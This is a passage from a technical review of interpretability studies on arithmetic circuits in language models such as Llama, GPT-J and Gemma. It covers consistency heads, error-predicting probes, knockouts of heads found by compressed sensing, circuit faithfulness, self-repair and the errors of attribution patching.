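The models usually accepted "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples" as correct, although all four always gave the right result when they had to complete the equation themselves. They seem to check mainly whether the result in the equation matches the number in the final answer.

The last column lists what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. At the final answer, these heads attend strongly to the digits of the earlier result if the two numbers match. When both contain the same mistake, the heads behave much as they do when there is no mistake.

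To test them, the team ran prompts with the same mistake in both places, but gave a few of these heads the attention pattern from a prompt in which the numbers disagree. All four models then detected far more of the mistakes. But the team had to multiply the patterns by more than 3, so the attention weights no longer added up to one. The heads can clearly influence the verdict, but this test exaggerates their normal effect.

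The search may also have favoured heads that match numbers. Its prompts contained either no mistake or a mistake in one place, so they differed in whether the two numbers matched. Patching would tend to find parts that respond to that difference. The low accuracy on repeated mistakes is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the search.

Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute the failure to the order of the layers. A linear probe could reliably decode the correct result only in the higher layers, but the consistency heads are in the lower and middle layers. A head can use only what the layers below it have computed, even at earlier token positions, so a head in layer 12 can't use a result that forms in a higher layer.

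They tested this by copying the result from an upper layer to a lower one. Qwen2.5 splits 16 into the tokens "1" and "6". At the "1", the model predicts the next digit, so its upper layers contain information about the correct digit, 3. They copied the residual stream at the "1" from layer 22 and added it to the stream at the "6" in layer 1, where all the later layers could use it. Accuracy on repeated mistakes rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on mistakes in the equation alone didn't fall much. Qwen2.5 Math and Phi-3 also improved considerably, but Llama only modestly.

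This is good evidence that the Qwen models would catch more mistakes if the result were available earlier, but timing doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Phi-3 fits the explanation, because it detects the most repeated mistakes and a probe can partly read the result in its middle layers. Qwen2.5 Math also has some of the result in its middle layers, yet it detects the fewest.

### Predicting an error from the activations

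In *The Validation Gap*, the experimenters planted the mistakes. Sun and colleagues studied mistakes that Gemma 2 2B made itself. They used 800 additions, chosen so that the model got about half of them wrong, and trained probes at the "=" to identify the hundreds digit. One of these, the circular probe, projects the residual stream $x$ onto two learned directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ and turns the resulting angle into a digit:

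$$\hat{y} = \frac{10}{2\pi}\,\operatorname{atan2}(w_1^{\top}x,\; w_2^{\top}x)$$

In the last few of the 26 layers, this probe identified the model's next output digit about 92% of the time. A separate probe for the correct digit was also right more than 90% of the time. A probe that placed the digits along a straight line failed at both tasks, which fits the evidence that models represent numbers partly as angles.

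The probe for the correct digit might have learned to add the operands itself. Sun and colleagues think this unlikely, because the operands are readable at layer 5 but the correct digit is readable only much later. They suggest that the late layers contain partial information about the right answer that the model doesn't fully use.

An error detector can compare the two probes' outputs and flag a sum if they differ, or a single classifier can predict whether the model will be right. Most of the detectors tested were over 90% accurate in the late layers, and the best reached about 95%.

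This accuracy would be less impressive in normal use, where Gemma gets only about 1% of such sums wrong. Suppose a detector catches 95% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. In 10,000 sums, it would catch 95 of the 100 errors but also flag 495 correct answers, so only about one in six flagged answers would be wrong.

The detectors may also be responding partly to the difficulty of a sum rather than to whether the answer is wrong. If most errors come from sums with awkward carries and most correct answers from easy ones, difficulty alone would predict many of the errors. Testing the detectors on equally difficult sums, some answered correctly and some incorrectly, would test this.

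The detectors trained on plain sums carried over fairly well to GSM8K problems that need only addition, where Gemma wrote each step as an equation. They were about 85% accurate there. Sun and colleagues then used a detector at layer 25 to decide when to ask the model to redo a step. It flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. With the best wording of the request, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct ones unchanged.

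The detector found errors much more reliably than the model corrected them. The repeated step contains the same numbers, so it probably leads to much the same calculation. Since the correct digit is often readable from the activations, using the probe's digit for flagged steps might work better than asking the model again.

### Written-out working and calculators

Written working removes some of the limits described here. Once a model has written an intermediate result, even its lowest layers can use it, so the model doesn't need to do the whole calculation before it starts to answer. This fits the large gains Cheng and colleagues found. The error detectors were less reliable when Gemma wrote its working freely; they were at most 72% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. A system that calls a calculator doesn't need to add correctly itself, but it still has to read the problem and pass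 on the right numbers.

There is little direct evidence about how the located parts behave in current systems that write out their working or use a calculator. Even *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, published in 2026, covers only small base models that answer in one token. The circuits are therefore more useful for explaining one-step errors in small open models than errors in these current systems.

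## Where the experiments agree, and what depends on the method

The main experiments differ in almost every design choice, from the model to the way of disabling a component. The last column of this table shows whether the located components, taken together, proved necessary or sufficient when tested.

| Study | Model | Unit | Counterfactual | Measure | Located set | Test of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
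| Stolfo and colleagues | GPT-J | Layer | Other operands or operator | Answer probabilities | Attention layers 11–18, MLP layers near 20 | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaMA 2 7B | Head | Same numbers, no calculation | Logit of the answer | 10 heads | Necessary |
| Yu and Ananiadou | Llama 7B | Head | None (zeroing) | Accuracy | 5 heads | Necessary, one at a time |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Head | Random prompt with another answer | Logit ratio | 6–20 heads, all MLP layers | Sufficient |
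| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Neuron | Random prompt with another answer | Logit ratio | 3,200 neurons per operation | Sufficient |
| *All for One* | Llama 3 8B | Attention layer | Average over prompts sharing a token | Accuracy | 2 layers | Both, for plain expressions |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Neuron | Other operands, then zeroing | Accuracy | 28 neurons | Both, within one layer |
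| Kisako and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Connection | Corrupted prompt | First token of the answer | 2.5% of connections | Partly sufficient |

In all these models, attention acts first at the last position and the MLP layers follow. The attention stage is near the middle of the network: layers 11 to 18 of 28 in GPT-J, mostly 12 to 17 of 32 in LLaMA 2, and 15 and 16 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. Much of this stage depends on a few heads, while thousands of neurons take part in the MLP stage. Multiplication needs more heads than addition in both LLaMA 2 and Llama 3 8B.

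The architecture guaranteed some of this agreement, because only attention heads can bring numbers to the last position. It didn't guarantee that the numbers would arrive separately, or that so few heads would be enough. Seven of the table's eight rows come from Llama models, so the evidence is less varied than it looks.

The experiments agree most specifically on heads 15.13 and 16.21 in Llama 3 8B. Nikankin et al. and *All for One* both found that these heads read the operands, and a third search later found the same heads by a very different method.

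### Disabling heads in random groups

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that matter for mathematics, code, swearing and rhyming. Compressed sensing is a way to recover a long list of mostly zero values from a small number of measurements. Here the values are the effects of disabling each head. The researchers zero a random group of heads, record the accuracy, repeat this with other groups and estimate the effects $x_j$ by minimising

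$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \Phi_{ij}x_j\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |x_j|$$

$M$ is the number of runs, $y_i$ is the accuracy in run $i$, $\beta_0$ is the estimated accuracy with no heads disabled, and $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if run $i$ disables head $j$ and 0 otherwise. The last term pushes most of the effects to zero.

For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the search took 100 runs on 100 GSM8K problems, with about 20 of the 1,024 heads disabled in each. Testing every head separately takes 1,024 runs, and a greedy search that adds one head at a time takes 5,120 to find five. The intact model scores 78.5% on GSM8K and 85.3% on a separate set of arithmetic questions. This table shows the change in percentage points.

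| Heads disabled | GSM8K | Arithmetic questions | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five found on GSM8K, zeroed | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
| The same, replaced by their mean | −36.3 | −55.4 | −1.0 |
| Five found on arithmetic questions, zeroed | −37.2 | −67.2 | −0.2 |
| Five random heads, zeroed | −6.0 | +0.9 | −1.1 |

Zeroing the top five heads also lowered GSM8K accuracy in the other five models, by 23 to 61 points. The Llama 3.1 model writes out its reasoning on GSM8K, so its top heads evidently matter for more than answers given in one step. But the heads aren't enough by themselves. In preliminary experiments, the models did poorly when Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and disabled most of the others.

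Only heads 15.13 and 16.21 are found consistently. Together they account for a drop of about 35 points on GSM8K, and they appear in every reported list of mathematics heads for this model, whichever search produced it. The other three places in the lists mostly change from one search to the next, as expected when 100 runs disable each head only about twice. On average, 100 runs found one of the two strongest heads from the head-by-head search, and 300 runs found two thirds of them. The finding therefore depends at least as much on the exhaustive searches as on compressed sensing.

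Head 2.2, which reads the operator in Nikankin and colleagues' circuits, isn't in any of these lists. The model may use other heads to read a word such as "plus", or several heads may each contribute.

Bair and colleagues also found heads that matter for nearly every skill, which they call universal heads and exclude from the results for single skills. Zeroing head 1.31 reduced accuracy on the arithmetic questions to zero and lowered it by 47.8 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a text, but lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.2 points. Zhang and colleagues used the humanities questions of MMLU to check that their knockout in LLaMA 2 hadn't damaged the model's general abilities. Head 1.31 could be mistaken for an arithmetic head under a similar check.

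### Why the studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues found no key head below layer 11 in LLaMA 2, whereas head 2.2 is in all four of Nikankin and colleagues' circuits for Llama 3 8B. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues held the other heads fixed, so they measured only effects that reach the logits directly or through MLP layers. Nikankin and colleagues let everything after the patched head respond, which gives the total effect. As an invented example, suppose that patching an early head lowers the answer's logit by 3, and that 2.8 of this comes from changes in later heads. Nikankin and colleagues would measure a drop of 3, and Zhang and colleagues a drop of 0.2.

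The models themselves may also differ. LLaMA 2 has heads in layers 11 and 14 that attend to the operator, so it may not need an early head that does this. Patching its early heads while letting the later ones respond would show which explanation is right.

The studies also disagree about how many layers bring in the numbers. Zhang and colleagues found LLaMA 2's ten strongest heads spread over layers 11 to 30, but *All for One* found that Llama 3 8B needs attention in only two layers. Zhang and colleagues looked for every head that contributes, while *All for One* looked for the smallest set that is enough, and a head can contribute without being needed. Zhang and colleagues' 36 templates also included short stories, which the two-layer version of Llama 3 8B can't handle.

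Tokenisers probably explain less of this difference. LLaMA 2 has to collect two tokens for each two-digit number, but *All for One* still found an eight-layer transfer stage in GPT-J, which reads such numbers as single tokens. The tokeniser has more effect on what a study can detect. If LLaMA 2 only has to produce the 6 of 76, components that compute the tens digit won't seem important.

Faithfulness scores are even harder to compare. For addition in Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues' six heads and all the MLP layers reached 0.97. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports 0.92 for addition with 5% of the connections in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Kisako and colleagues reached only 0.58 with 2.5% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B, but their problems had two operations, and Nikankin and colleagues kept every MLP layer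 intact. The scores are also calculated differently. Nikankin and colleagues divide the correct answer's logit by the highest logit, while Rai and colleagues subtract the counterfactual answer's logit. Accuracy differs from both scores because it also depends on the model's margin.

The accounts of the MLP layers may also look more different than they are because the studies used different ranges of operands. Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence for the helix comes from operands up to 99. If a circle with period 100 indicates that the sum of two such operands ends in 58, the sum can only be 58 or 158. With Nikankin and colleagues' operands of up to 300, six sums end in 58, so neurons that respond to a range of sums have more candidates to rule out. Each experiment may have made a different part of the same method easier to see.

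The range also affects division, where about half of Nikankin and colleagues' prompts have the answer 0. A model can get these right just by comparing the operands, which may help explain why their division circuit needs only six heads while their multiplication circuit needs 20.

### Do formats differ only in how the numbers travel?

One possible explanation for the transfer results is that the format determines how numbers reach the last position, and the calculation after that is shared. The two-layer route in *All for One* works for plain expressions but fails on almost every story or piece of code, while many of the same late neurons matter in all three formats. Feucht and colleagues' patches between months and additions are the best evidence for a shared calculation, because the result arrives before the model has turned it into a month.

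The claim about routes is too strong, though, because some heads that fetch numbers also serve more than one format. Disabling the heads found on LLaMA 2's simpler prompts lowers accuracy on SVAMP word problems by about two thirds, much as it does on the original prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads found on GSM8K also matter for the separate arithmetic questions, and the reverse is true as well. (GSM8K is weaker evidence here, since the model may write its own equations while it works, and the heads may be reading those.)

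The results fit better if the final step is shared but the earlier steps aren't. In code, for example, the numbers might first take an indirect route that the subgraph in *All for One* doesn't allow, before the usual heads fetch them. To test this, researchers could zero heads 15.13 and 16.21 in an otherwise intact Llama 3 8B and give it story and code problems to answer in one token. If the model fails, the routes probably meet at these heads.

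Rai and colleagues' results for addition are compatible with this version. They searched for separate circuits on variants of the task in Llama 3.1 8B and tested whether each circuit also worked on the other variant, allowing for noise. The circuits transferred in both directions for three of the five pairs of variants, and in only one direction for the other two. In one of those two, the circuit for three-operand sums also worked on two-operand sums, but the two-operand circuit did not work on three-operand sums. One would expect this if the model reuses its two-operand heads and adds another for the third number. However, five pairs from one model are limited evidence.

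### One circuit can hold two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues are mainly concerned that a faithful circuit may combine several mechanisms. To show this, they mixed additions with short texts that list which object is in which box and end just before naming the contents of one box. If the key is in box D, for example, the model should complete "Box D contains the" with "key". They then searched for a single circuit. These are the faithfulness scores for circuits with 5% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B.

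| Circuit found on | Addition | Box sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box sentences | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task does poorly on the other task, yet the mixed circuit does well on both. Of its connections, 15% come only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit and 28% from both. So a high score doesn't show that all the prompts rely on the same mechanism. The same is true for arithmetic datasets with several wordings or operations. Nikankin and colleagues reduced the risk of mistaking several mechanisms for one by searching for a separate circuit for each operation.

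Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections seem to matter for each one before searching for a circuit. They tested 136 pairs of task variants across four tasks and three models. In seven pairs, none of which involved arithmetic, neither variant's circuit worked on the other, and the grouping mostly separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the groups weren't consistently more informative than random ones, so the method may not reveal much about variants of addition.

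### One behaviour can have several circuits

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied the opposite case, in which several circuits support the same behaviour. They used GPT-2 and Pythia-160M and did not test arithmetic. Their method learns which connections to keep, with rewards for accuracy and for using few connections. On later searches it adds a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier circuit:

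$$\mathcal{L}_{overlap} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

$E$ is the set of all connections, $R$ is the earlier circuit, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is close to 1 when the search is likely to keep connection $e$.

Chen and colleagues found two circuits, one of 1,158 connections and one of 1,289, for completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero, but they shared only 96 connections. Across 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that tasks don't have a single, privileged mechanism.

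The overlap between the two circuits is about twice what chance would produce, though it was reported as close to chance. GPT-2 has roughly 32,500 connections, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, two circuits found from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%, compared with 4.1% with the penalty. Searches without the penalty therefore agree more than the headline result suggests.

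The search may also put together a circuit that works alone but that the intact model doesn't use, because it chooses connections by how well they perform when everything else is set to zero, which never happens in normal use. When Chen and colleagues removed the smaller circuit and kept everything else, the model got only 46% of the sentences right, although at least 92% of the larger circuit remained. The few shared connections may be essential, and the search deliberately favours circuits whose removal ruins performance, but the result is still hard to reconcile with two mechanisms that each support the task independently.

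Most of the arithmetic studies list heads, layers or neurons rather than connections, so the finding applies to them less directly. The two name circuits overlap by 64% in their heads and MLP layers. But each uses about 70% of these components, so random sets of the same sizes would overlap by about 54%.

For arithmetic, alternative sets of components that also work seem more likely among the late neurons than among the attention heads that bring numbers to the last position. Many late neurons support the same answer. Numbers can reach the last position only through attention, and several searches have found the same two heads there in Llama 3 models. GPT-J spreads the fetching of numbers over more heads, so a short list of heads for that model is less likely to be the only one that works.

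### When other parts compensate

Later components sometimes change their output after a knockout and restore part of what was lost, which is called self-repair. Wang and colleagues' backup heads in GPT-2 are one example. Chen and colleagues also cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who described self-repair in whole layers as well as heads and called it the hydra effect.

Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is. In an invented example, head A normally adds 3 to the right answer's logit, and head B adds 2 only when A is disabled. Disabling A alone lowers the logit by only 1, and disabling B alone has no effect. Disabling both lowers it by 3, although the separate effects add up to 1.

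Bair and colleagues' regression assumes that effects roughly add up and treats the rest as noise. Disabling heads in groups could in principle reveal a pair like A and B, but with 100 runs and 2% of the heads disabled in each, a given pair has only about a 4% chance of ever being disabled together. Path patching avoids part of the problem by holding later heads fixed, though the MLP layers can still compensate.

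Single knockouts can be misleading, and GPT-2 gives an extreme example. Chen and colleagues found three connections that together are enough for the model to get 86.7% of the name sentences right with everything else set to zero. Removing any one of the three from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, so a search that removes one connection at a time would miss them all. Removing any two lowers accuracy to about 31%.

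Disabling any one of GPT-J's five most important heads for arithmetic hardly affects addition. Later components may compensate for the loss (self-repair), or alternative routes may already be active before the knockout. Comparing the later components' outputs before and after the knockout would help distinguish these explanations. Yu and Ananiadou did this for neurons in Llama 7B and found that the important ones became much less active. But they had chosen the neurons whose support for the answer fell most, which would exclude any that compensated.

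### How far to trust the gradient estimates

Attribution patching is another source of disagreement, because it estimates effects from gradients instead of measuring them. Zhang and Wang compared its estimates with full patching in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error varied from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. The main tests covered completing names, recalling facts and choosing a later year, but not sums.

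| Task in Llama 3.1 8B | Error of attribution patching | Error after correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a name | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Choosing a later year | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Recalling a fact | 53.2% | 48.7% |

Such errors can change which components enter a circuit. In GPT-2, head 4.11 has the seventh-largest effect on completing names, but attribution patching ranks it 27th. Zhang and Wang propose a score that identifies many of these cases without full patching:

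$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla_a M \cdot \delta|}$$

The score is the size of the first term that the estimate leaves out, divided by the size of the estimate. In the earlier example, where $M = a^2$ and $a$ goes from 1 to 3, both are 4, so the score is 1 and the error is as large as the estimate. Head 4.11 scores 1.32. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

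The errors depend heavily on what researchers patch. In Pythia-410M, the typical error was about 35% for the input to a neuron's nonlinear function but only about 4% for its output. The low error for outputs is reassuring for shortlists based on neurons' activations, which are these outputs. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* used attribution patching only to make a shortlist and then patched those neurons in full, so a bad estimate could have kept a neuron off the list but could not have distorted the result for one on it.

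Kisako and colleagues' circuits depend more on gradient estimates. They use EAP-IG, which reduces the error in these estimates by averaging the gradient over several points. But according to Zhang and Wang, a 2026 variance analysis by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet found that EAP-IG's results are unstable when the prompts or settings change. Chen and colleagues found similar instability with the simpler version of the method in GPT-2, where changing only the names in the sentences produced different circuits.

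Some of the differences between the models Kisako and colleagues studied, such as Llama's unusual grouping of the ten tasks, could therefore be noise. Repeating the search on several fresh samples of 500 prompt pairs would show whether Llama's results differ more from the other models' results than they vary from sample to sample.
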